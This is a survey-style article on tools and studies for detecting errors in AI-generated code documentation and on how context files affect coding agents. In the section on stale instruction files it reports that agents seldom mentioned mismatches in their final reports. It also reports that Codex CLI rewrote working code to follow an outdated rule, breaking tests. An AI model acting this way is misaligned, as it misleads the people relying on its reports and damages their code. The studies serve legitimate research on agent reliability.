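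The score comes from Bayes' rule. Suppose a test passes 80% of the time if the comment is accurate and 60% of the time if it isn't. Each pass multiplies the odds that the comment is accurate by 0.8/0.6, or 1.33, and each failure multiplies them by 0.2/0.4, or one half, so one failure outweighs two passes. In the experiment, the score worked best when a failure counted more than ten times as much as a pass, probably because one false statement makes a comment inaccurate even if its other statements pass their tests.

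Kang and colleagues tried the method on comments written by GPT-3.5 Turbo, using the same model to write the tests. They excluded errors that tests can't detect, such as misstated intent. The score ranked an accurate comment above an inaccurate one 67% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Rejecting comments below a certain score removed 46% of the inaccurate comments and kept 72% of the accurate ones. In a batch of 300 comments, 100 of them inaccurate, this cutoff would reject 102 comments, of which 56 would be accurate. The share of inaccurate comments would fall only from 33% to 27%.

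Nine existing methods did worse. Four of them compare comments with code, two of these by prompting GPT-3.5 Turbo alone. Another four measure how similar a comment is to the human-written one or to the code, and the last looks for wrong answers in conversations about software libraries. None had a statistically significant relation to accuracy. For the best of them, chance alone would produce a relation at least as strong about one time in six. The test used only 141 comments, so it could have missed a weak relation.

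Document testing also raises false alarms. One correct comment failed most of its tests because they needed a data file that didn't exist. Another stated that a method was no longer supported and might be removed. The model took this to mean that calling the method would have no effect, but the method still worked.

*CASCADE* (Kiecker, Sparka and colleagues, 2026) filters out bad tests by also having the model write a new version of the method from the documentation alone and running every test on both versions. It raises an alarm only if the original fails a test that the new version passes, and the new version passes every test that the original passes.

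For example, the documentation of `startsWithAny`, a method in a widely used Java library, described it as case-insensitive. A test based on this would check that the method treats "HELLO World!" as starting with "hell". The original code fails this test because it is case-sensitive, while a version written from the documentation passes. If the model had misread the documentation and written a faulty test, both versions would probably have failed, and CASCADE would have ignored the test.

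Kiecker and colleagues collected 71 wrong descriptions that developers had later corrected, and tested several checkers on both the wrong and the corrected versions. In a second test, they added other methods and their descriptions, so that only one description in ten was wrong. CASCADE and the direct questions in the table both used GPT-4.1 mini.

| Checker | Precision, half wrong | Precision, one in ten wrong | Recall |
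|---|---|---|---|
| "Are they consistent?" (method only) | 53% | 15% | 67% |
| "Is there an inconsistency?" (method only) | 56% | 10% | 54% |
| "Are they consistent?" (whole class) | 55% | 20% | 46% |
| "Is there an inconsistency?" (whole class) | 59% | 11% | 29% |
| Alarm only if all four answers report an error | 54% | 11% | 10% |
| DocChecker, a trained classifier, line by line | 49% | 10% | 96% |
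| CASCADE | 88% | 39% | 21% |

Asking the model directly was only slightly more precise than flagging every description, which would give a precision of 50% in the first test and 10% in the second. CASCADE was much more precise but found only about 15 of the 71 errors.

CASCADE's precision fell in the second test because the test included many more correct descriptions that could set off false alarms. If only 2% of descriptions were wrong, the same detection and false alarm rates would give a precision of about 10%. These estimates may be too low, because the researchers assumed that the added descriptions were correct and some may not have been. On other projects in Java, C# and Rust, CASCADE found 13 previously unreported errors, and developers have fixed 10 of them.

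*METAMON* (2025) describes the reverse procedure, in which a test generator records what the code does and a language model then checks whether that behaviour matches the documentation. The evaluation used 9,482 pairs of Java methods and descriptions, half of them with buggy code. Kiecker and colleagues object that many bugs don't contradict the documentation, and that the pairs with buggy code are therefore not reliable examples of documentation errors.

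A failed test shows that the text and the code disagree, but not which is wrong. *DocPrism* (Xu, Wahab and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a function that is documented as returning the highest index plus one but returns just the highest index. Only somebody who knows the project can decide whether to change the documentation or the code.

### Comparing each change with the repository

READU, the README checker by Baek and colleagues, looks for documentation that a change to the project has made false. It uses DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open-weight model, at every stage.

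A filter first discards changes that are unlikely to affect documentation. It keeps any change that edits a documentation file and uses the model to judge the rest from their changed lines. The filter discarded 4,196 of 6,000 changes, including 9 of the 268 changes in which any tool in the study had found a real documentation error.

Two agents then examine each remaining change. The internal checker compares the documentation with the repository. In the Linux example of the renamed `mmap` field, this agent searched the documentation for related terms and found the outdated guide. It had to read each mention in context, because the guide also uses `mmap()` for an operation that hadn't changed, and replacing every `mmap` would have created a new error. The agent reported the outdated lines and the lines of code that contradicted them.

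The external checker looks up facts outside the repository by requesting web addresses, querying package registries and downloading packages. It found the login provider missing from Spring Boot's documentation by reading the code of Spring Security, a separate project that Spring Boot uses.

Next, a judge reviews the alarms in a single call to the model. It rejects speculation and errors that predate the change, and merges duplicates. A repair agent then writes a correction for each remaining alarm. In the Linux example, it updated the field's name in the guide, and the maintainers accepted the patch.

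Baek and colleagues ran READU on 1,000 changes from each of six popular projects. It raised 325 alarms, of which 244 were correct, a precision of 75%. The repair agent correctly fixed 217 of the 244 errors. The average cost was less than a cent per change. Codex Review, OpenAI's general tool for reviewing code changes, found 64 real errors with a precision of 63%.

The researchers reported 66 errors to the projects, including some from an earlier run. Maintainers had confirmed 44 and fixed 26. The other 22 went to three projects that had not replied, so no maintainer had rejected a report. But two of those three projects, Ollama and AutoGPT, account for 195 of the 244 errors, so the only evidence for most of the errors is the researchers' own labels. Two of the researchers independently labelled 292 alarms and agreed on 92%.

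The paper doesn't report recall because nobody has a complete list of the errors in those 6,000 changes. But Codex Review and another general-purpose agent each found errors that no other agent found, 78 in total, so READU's recall can't be above 76%. Excluding the typos and formatting faults among those 78 raises the limit to about 82%. The true figure could be far lower because this calculation leaves out errors that no tool found.

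### How much work the alarms create

READU raised 325 alarms, and 81 were false. Xu and colleagues needed 5 to 15 minutes to check each function that their own tool flagged. At ten minutes per alarm, a maintainer would spend 54 hours checking all 325, including 13.5 hours on the false ones. That averages about 13 minutes for each real error confirmed.

For a large project, the time people spend checking alarms costs much more than the computing. Linux had 88,707 changes in the year from which Baek and colleagues took their sample, and READU raised 32 alarms per 1,000 Linux changes. At that rate it would raise about 2,800 alarms a year, or nearly eight a day. Running it for a year would cost about $590 at the study's average price, but checking the alarms would take about 470 hours.

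READU's judge reduces this work but also discards real errors. Without the judge, READU reported 275 real errors and 180 false alarms. The judge removed 99 of the false alarms and 31 of the real errors. It is worth using if those 31 errors are outdated link names, but not if they include a wrong licence.

Whether an alarm is false also depends on the task. In 32 of the 81 cases, READU found a plausible inconsistency that predated the change. A maintainer who also wants to know about old errors might consider up to 85% of the alarms useful.

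### Asking a model to judge each claim

A model that compares a function with its documentation will nearly always find something to report. When Xu and colleagues asked models to find inconsistencies between code and documentation in 1,991 functions from 20 popular projects, Llama 3.1 70B flagged at least 90% of the functions in each programming language and GPT-4.1 at least 82%. Many of the reported inconsistencies were details missing from the documentation, which is normal because documentation is meant to be shorter than code.

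Their tool, DocPrism, has the model sort the problems it reports into broken promises, contradictions and omissions. An ordinary program then deletes the omissions. This reduced the share of flagged functions to between 14% and 19%, with a precision of 63%. Excluding false alarms, 11% of the functions had a real error, although the projects are well maintained and, according to Xu and colleagues, developers wrote the documentation.

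They also tested C4RLLaMA, which other researchers had trained specifically for this task. Its precision was 83% on a standard test set but only 8% on real Java code, where it flagged all 500 functions. Each error in the standard set pairs an old comment with newer code, a combination that never existed in any project. A checker's score on such pairs may therefore be a poor guide to its performance on a real repository.

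Other checkers split the text into claims before judging it, as was done in the comparison of DeepWiki and MemDocAgent. The sentence "trackfold reads GPX and KML files and stops if one is empty" contains three claims, and the judge should label each one supported, contradicted or undecided. A judge that is given only the unfinished KML reader will probably label the KML claim supported, although no command uses that code.

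*HalluJudge* applies this idea to generated review comments and counts a comment as hallucinated if any of its claims lacks support in the code change. One such comment warned of an attack on the database, although the change contained no database query. Researchers judged 32 of 143 comments from Atlassian's projects to be hallucinated. Gemini 3, instructed to look for evidence on both sides before deciding, gave the best results, with a reported precision and recall of 85%.

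Gemini 3's 85% recall appears to be an average over the comments with and without hallucinations, weighted by the size of each group. It probably isn't the share of the 32 hallucinations that Gemini 3 found, because no whole number out of 32 comes to 85%. If it is a weighted average, a judge that approved every comment would have a recall of 78%.

The paper also compares HalluJudge with developers' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions to 557 other comments. HalluJudge's approval hardly predicted a thumbs-up. Developers liked 67% to 72% of the comments it approved, depending on the model and instructions, compared with 66% of all 557. The reactions are also a poor measure of accuracy, because a thumbs-down can mean that a comment was true but unhelpful.

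Liu and colleagues searched the models' calculations for signs of error instead of asking a model whether the text was correct. They used 26 measures, such as the probability a model assigned to each word and how strongly each part of the code change influenced it. Given one hallucinated and one sound text, the best single measure identified the hallucination 57% of the time for review comments and 62% for commit messages. Combining measures raised these rates to 69% and 75%.

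One of their examples shows why confidence is a weak signal of accuracy. A generated review comment asked the programmer to pass `tlsClientConfig` to a function, which the code already did. A model assigned high confidence scores to those words because they appeared in the code it was reading. The actual change, an added `false`, had almost no influence on the comment.

### When the checker repeats the writer's mistake

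A checker that relies on the same incorrect file as the writer will usually miss the error. Suppose trackfold's package metadata still lists the MIT license and a model copies that into the README. A second model that checks the README against the metadata will confirm the error, even if the two models come from different companies. It has to read the LICENSE file to find the mistake. In the Codebook case, a checker could have wrongly confirmed the VS Code claim by relying on the installation instructions in the unfinished extension's folder.

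Models can also share mistakes that come from training or from how they process text. Nobody appears to have measured directly how often this happens in documentation, but some results suggest that it does. GPT-3.5 Turbo's judgments of its own comments had no significant relation to their accuracy. Stronger evidence comes from Kiecker and colleagues' test, in which one model answered four direct questions about each description. If the model's mistakes had been independent, all four answers would have wrongly reported an error in about one of the 71 corrected descriptions. The published rates imply that this happened in six. Some descriptions are probably harder to judge than others, which would also produce such agreement. In either case, repeated votes from one model add less information than they seem to.

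Agreement between different models is hard to interpret too. Ghrab and colleagues had four models score documentation for PyMedPhys and took the close agreement between their scores as a sign of reliability. But the judges came from the same four families as the models that wrote the documentation, and no human expert checked the scores. The paper gives only averages over the four judges, so readers can't tell whether any judge favoured documentation from its own family.

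There is also evidence that a model can catch its own errors. GPT-3.5 Turbo couldn't judge its comments directly, but the tests it wrote helped separate accurate comments from inaccurate ones. Running the tests provided information the model didn't have when it wrote the comments. Spracklen and colleagues also found that models could often recognise package names they had invented. Using the same model as writer and checker is therefore less of a problem when the checker gets new evidence, such as a test result or a reply from the package registry.

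### Errors that none of these methods finds well

Tests, scanners and models work poorly when the repository doesn't contain the fact needed to check a claim. A test can show that trackfold's KML code parses a file, but not whether the maintainer is willing to support KML. If a bug makes `--gap` work in feet and the README gives the unit as feet, a test based on the README will pass despite the bug. A scanner can report a missing LICENSE file but can't determine which licence the author wanted.

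Missing warnings are also difficult to detect. READU found 48 omissions of newly added features or options, typically because a list in the documentation no longer matched the code. When a README fails to mention that a program overwrites files, there is no such list to compare with the code, and a model asked to look for anything missing will report too much, as the DocPrism experiment showed.

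## What follows when generated documentation is used without review

Reviewers and checking tools can find many errors before publication, but much generated documentation shows no sign of having been checked. Once it is in a repository, people rely on it when installing software, and coding agents load it into their sessions. Researchers have measured some of the effects on agents, but the harm to people is known mostly from individual cases.

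### How much goes unchecked

*Who Writes the Docs in SE 3.0?* (Yamasaki, Joshua and colleagues, 2026) covers documentation pull requests from popular GitHub projects, 1,478 by coding agents and 519 by people. These counts aren't evidence that agents write most documentation, because they come from AIDev, a dataset that has 33,596 pull requests by agents but only a sample of 6,618 by people, and that leaves out projects where no agent works. Also, 29% of the agents' pull requests labeled as documentation changed no documentation file.

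The researchers then found 119 files that a person had edited after an agent. In 41 of them (34.5%), the person deleted nothing. Few deletions may mean poor checking, but they may also mean that the text was good, and Yamasaki and colleagues did not examine the edits or review discussions that could show which. The 119 files also exclude those that no person edited after an agent. Across all the pull requests, 66% of the files had edits only from agents.

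A second study of AIDev, *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026), looks directly at reviews for changes of every kind. It found no recorded review for 61% of the 33,596 agent pull requests and only agent reviewers for another 23%, so 84% had no visible human reviewer. Duma and colleagues warn that a maintainer can read a change without leaving a comment, so the share that no person checked may be lower.

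Human review was similarly uncommon for pull requests written by people. In projects that had both kinds, 70% of agents' pull requests and 69% of people's had no visible human reviewer. But among pull requests that were reviewed, people alone reviewed 25% of those by people and only 8% of those by agents. About a quarter of the human comments on agents' work were commands to an agent, such as to fix a formatting failure, compared with under 2% on people's work.

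### People who rely on a false sentence

How much harm an error does depends partly on how soon someone notices it. An install command for an invented package usually fails within seconds, unless somebody has registered the name, as happened with `huggingface-cli`. That package was empty, so its thousands of downloads are evidence that the command spread, but not that it harmed anyone.

A wrong description of a setting takes longer to notice because the program may start normally. It can also create work for maintainers, as when OpenWrt users reported bugs that existed only in DeepWiki's descriptions. A wrong licence line may go unnoticed until a company's lawyers examine a finished product, when the mistake costs the most. Nobody appears to have documented a legal dispute that began with a licence line written by a language model, but disputes over other licensing mistakes make it reasonable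 to fear one.

### Whether context files help coding agents

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four coding agents on 438 programming tasks from real projects, with and without context files. Model-generated files lowered the success rate by 0.5% on one set of tasks and 2% on the other, differences that chance could easily explain, and raised the cost by 20% and 23%. Files written by the projects' own developers raised the success rate by 2.4%, which could also be chance, and raised the cost by up to 19%.

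The overviews in these files did not help agents find the relevant code sooner, but the agents did follow the files' instructions. They used `uv`, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. Gloaguen and colleagues advise leaving out generated context files for now. Stronger models have since replaced the ones they tested, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2.

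Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, found no clear effect with somewhat newer models either. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 53% of its runs without a context file and 56% with one, while GPT-5.5 passed 59% and 57%. The files were chosen partly for their quality. But with at most 17 tasks per agent, the experiment had a more than 40% chance of missing even a difference of 30 percentage points. Khatri's inspection of near misses suggests that the files made little difference because the agents usually had the facts they needed but made programming mistakes.

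A generated description helps an agent much more when the agent can't see the code. Arman and Molybog (2026), in *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents*, removed a source file and asked a model to rewrite it with a bug fixed. The model's code passed an average of 8% of the tests with only the bug report, and 71% with the best generated description of the file. The benefit disappeared in a larger test where agents could open the code. Of 58 tasks, the agent solved 33 with the bug report alone and 29 with a description added, a difference that may be due to chance.

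Arman and Molybog also show that documentation can describe a program accurately without helping a reader who needs to know its intended design. They wrote a small program that decides who may open a file. It applies its rules in the order it receives them, although the intended design ranks the rules by priority and lets a refusal override a permission of equal rank. A documentation generator called OpenWiki correctly described what the program did. A model that had to add a function following the intended design failed all four attempts with OpenWiki's text, just as it did with no documentation. It succeeded all four times with a description of the design. A README that gives trackfold's `--gap` in feet because a bug makes the program use feet would likewise describe the program's behavior but not its intended design.

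### What a wrong line does to an agent

Those experiments mostly used files that were assumed to be correct. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) instead tested three outdated lines from the context files of active projects. In 732 runs, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 fixed 22 small bugs with each line left outdated, corrected or removed. The table shows how often the two models used the old path and how many tool calls (single actions such as reading a file or running a command) Sonnet needed.

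| Outdated line | Runs that used the old path | Calls, outdated | Calls, corrected | Calls, removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A test command | 78 of 80 | 7.8 | 5.8 | 7.8 |
| A procedure for adding code | 55 of 80 | 7.9 | 6.8 | 7.8 |
| The location of a file | 0 of 84 | 5.3 | 5.5 | 5.3 |

The agents fixed the bug in nearly every run, whatever the file contained. The only clear increase in work was about two extra calls by Sonnet in the test command case, and even that result is tentative because it is one of many comparisons. None of the tasks required the file in the last row, so the zero doesn't show that wrong locations are always harmless.

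The outdated test command had a less visible effect. It pointed to a folder that no longer existed, so it ran no tests. But the agents usually passed the output through `tail`, a program that shows only the last lines, and the computer reported that `tail` had succeeded. As a result, the first check of the repair tested nothing in 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs with the outdated command. The agents nearly always recovered within a few calls, but they mentioned the mismatch in the final report in only 21 of the 133 runs where they used an old path. They never corrected the file, so the same error would occur in the next session.

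A wrong rule can do more damage because nothing fails when an agent follows it. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small Python projects in which the context file required one convention and the code used another. For example, the file might require `print` for messages where every module used a logging library. Claude Code and Codex CLI, running Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, then added a feature to each project. The agents' choices matched the file 90.1% of the time and the code 4.2%.

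Claude Code flagged the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs but still usually followed the file. Codex CLI seldom flagged it, and in 20 of its 80 runs it rewrote working code to match the file. The project's own tests then failed in 17 of those 20 runs.

Xu and Wu think this happens because the model receives the context file as an instruction and the code as tool output. Developers train models to give instructions priority over tool output so that they don't obey commands hidden in web pages. When the researchers added one sentence telling the agents to follow existing code when the two conflicted, 91.4% of choices matched the code and the rewriting stopped.

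The sentence would not suit every project. The project that is removing the MUI library still has 74 imports that break its rule against using MUI, so an agent that follows existing code might add more. An agent can't always tell an outdated description from a new goal. In the experiment, the researchers had decided in advance that the file was the outdated source.

*The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (2026) reports an even stronger result, with agents following a written standard over code that contradicted it in all 39 trials. They did so even when the standard was worse. For example, one standard had them divide money as floating-point numbers, which can introduce rounding errors, although the existing code safely counted whole cents.

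Both experiments used conflicts that the researchers constructed, so they measure what agents do when a rule is wrong, not how often rules are wrong. In real context files, about 98% of paths were correct, but the code already broke 18% of the checkable rules on the day the rules were written.

### Search engines and later models

A false sentence can also spread beyond its project. Codebook's maintainer worried that a public wiki exposes unfinished code to search engines. Copying can spread errors even faster. The invented package name `react-codeshift` reached 237 repositories as people reused instruction files.

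The larger concern is that later models will learn the errors. In theory, if a false package name appears on hundreds of pages, a model trained on them could repeat it with confidence instead of having to guess, as it would with a rare fact. A checker that searches the web might then find many pages that support the false name. Nobody appears to have traced an error from generated documentation through training into a later model's answers, so the size of this effect is unknown.

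### A licence line and a folder description

Whether a check is worth making depends on the expected cost of skipping it. Suppose a reviewer's time costs $60 an hour. A wrong licence line creates 200 hours of work, which costs $12,000 at the same rate. A wrong folder description causes two extra tool calls per agent session, at a cent each, and affects 1,000 sessions before anyone corrects it, for a total of $20. The figures in this example are invented. The estimated error rate for paths in context files is 2.2%.

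| | Licence line | Folder description |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it is wrong | 5% | 2.2% |
| Chance that the check reveals the error | 90% | 90% |
| Cost if nobody notices | $12,000 | $20 |
| Expected saving from the check | $540 | $0.40 |
| Cost of the check | $2 for two minutes | $1 for one minute |

The licence check saves many times what it costs, and would still save money if only one wrong licence line in 200 led to the full cost. Checking the folder by hand loses money unless about 2,500 sessions use the description, but a script can look up every path in the repository for almost nothing. The result would change if the line were a test command, because a repair that nobody has really tested could reach users.

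The maintainer handles the licence check, but the saving goes to a company the maintainer may never hear of. Generated contributions create a similar imbalance between contributors and maintainers.

### The burden on maintainers

In a 2026 survey of 234 open-source contributors and maintainers, 59% of maintainers said they receive more contributions since generative AI arrived, according to the Linux Foundation's *New LF Research Survey Shows Generative AI Cuts Open Source Coding Time*. Respondents estimated that 25% of incoming pull requests are low-quality "AI slop", and 31% in large projects. Carter adds in *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era* that 64% of maintainers of large projects report longer reviews because of AI-assisted contributions, and that burnout has replaced code quality as their main concern.

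These are opinions from a small sample about contributions in general, and they don't measure errors in documentation. The respondents also reported benefits, including spending roughly half as much time writing code. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) describes one project where the problem eased. The lead developer of curl, a tool for transferring data, complained in 2025 of a flood of worthless AI-written security reports. By April 2026 those had stopped, and curl was getting more and more good reports, nearly all made with AI's help.

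### What projects require

Many projects have no written rule on AI-assisted contributions. Zorz reports that about a third of the projects in the survey formally allow them and a tenth ban them. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites a separate count in which only 118 of GitHub's 1,000 most-starred repositories had AI policies. Of those policies, 78% permit AI assistance, 74% require human involvement and 51% require disclosure.

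The LLVM project, which develops widely used tools for building compilers, allows contributors to use AI tools but requires them to read and review generated code or text before asking anyone else to do so. This moves the first check to the person who saved time by using the model. The policy works only if contributors can recognise errors, and in the assertion experiment programmers recognised only about half of the incorrect claims. Requiring evidence, such as the output of an install command, would be easier to enforce than requiring careful reading.

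Some projects make a lighter demand, asking contributors to disclose AI use. Ghostty, a terminal program, accepts AI-assisted contributions if the contributor discloses them and a person takes part in the work. The Linux kernel project asks for an "Assisted-by:" line that names the tool and model. Reviewers who see such a line know that a claim may not have been checked by anyone from experience, and researchers could use it to measure error rates for generated text separately. But it doesn't show which claims are false, and people often leave it out. About one in five contributors in the survey never mention AI use, and most people who submitted the pull requests that maintainers had called slop did not disclose it either.

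Some projects refuse generated work altogether. In April 2024, the Linux distribution Gentoo banned contributions made with AI tools over concerns about copyright, quality and ethics. The ban covers all content, including documentation. A ban saves maintainers from judging each case, but it excludes accurate text and is hard to enforce, because style doesn't reliably show whether a person or a model wrote a text. It also can't stop an outside service from publishing a generated wiki about the project.

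The opposite view is that imperfect documentation is better than none. The OpenWrt maintainer, for example, found DeepWiki useful despite its errors. The experiments support this view for some kinds of text. An imperfect description helped a great deal when the model couldn't see the code, and Sonnet needed as many calls with no test command as with an outdated one.

A wrong rule in documentation can be worse than no rule. In *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, as summarised by Mehtiyev and colleagues, agents chose the better way of writing code every time when a written standard recommended it, 33% of the time without a standard, and never when the standard recommended the worse way. A wrong licence line can also be worse than a missing one, because a careful user who finds no licence will ask the maintainer, while a user who reads "MIT" may see no reason to.
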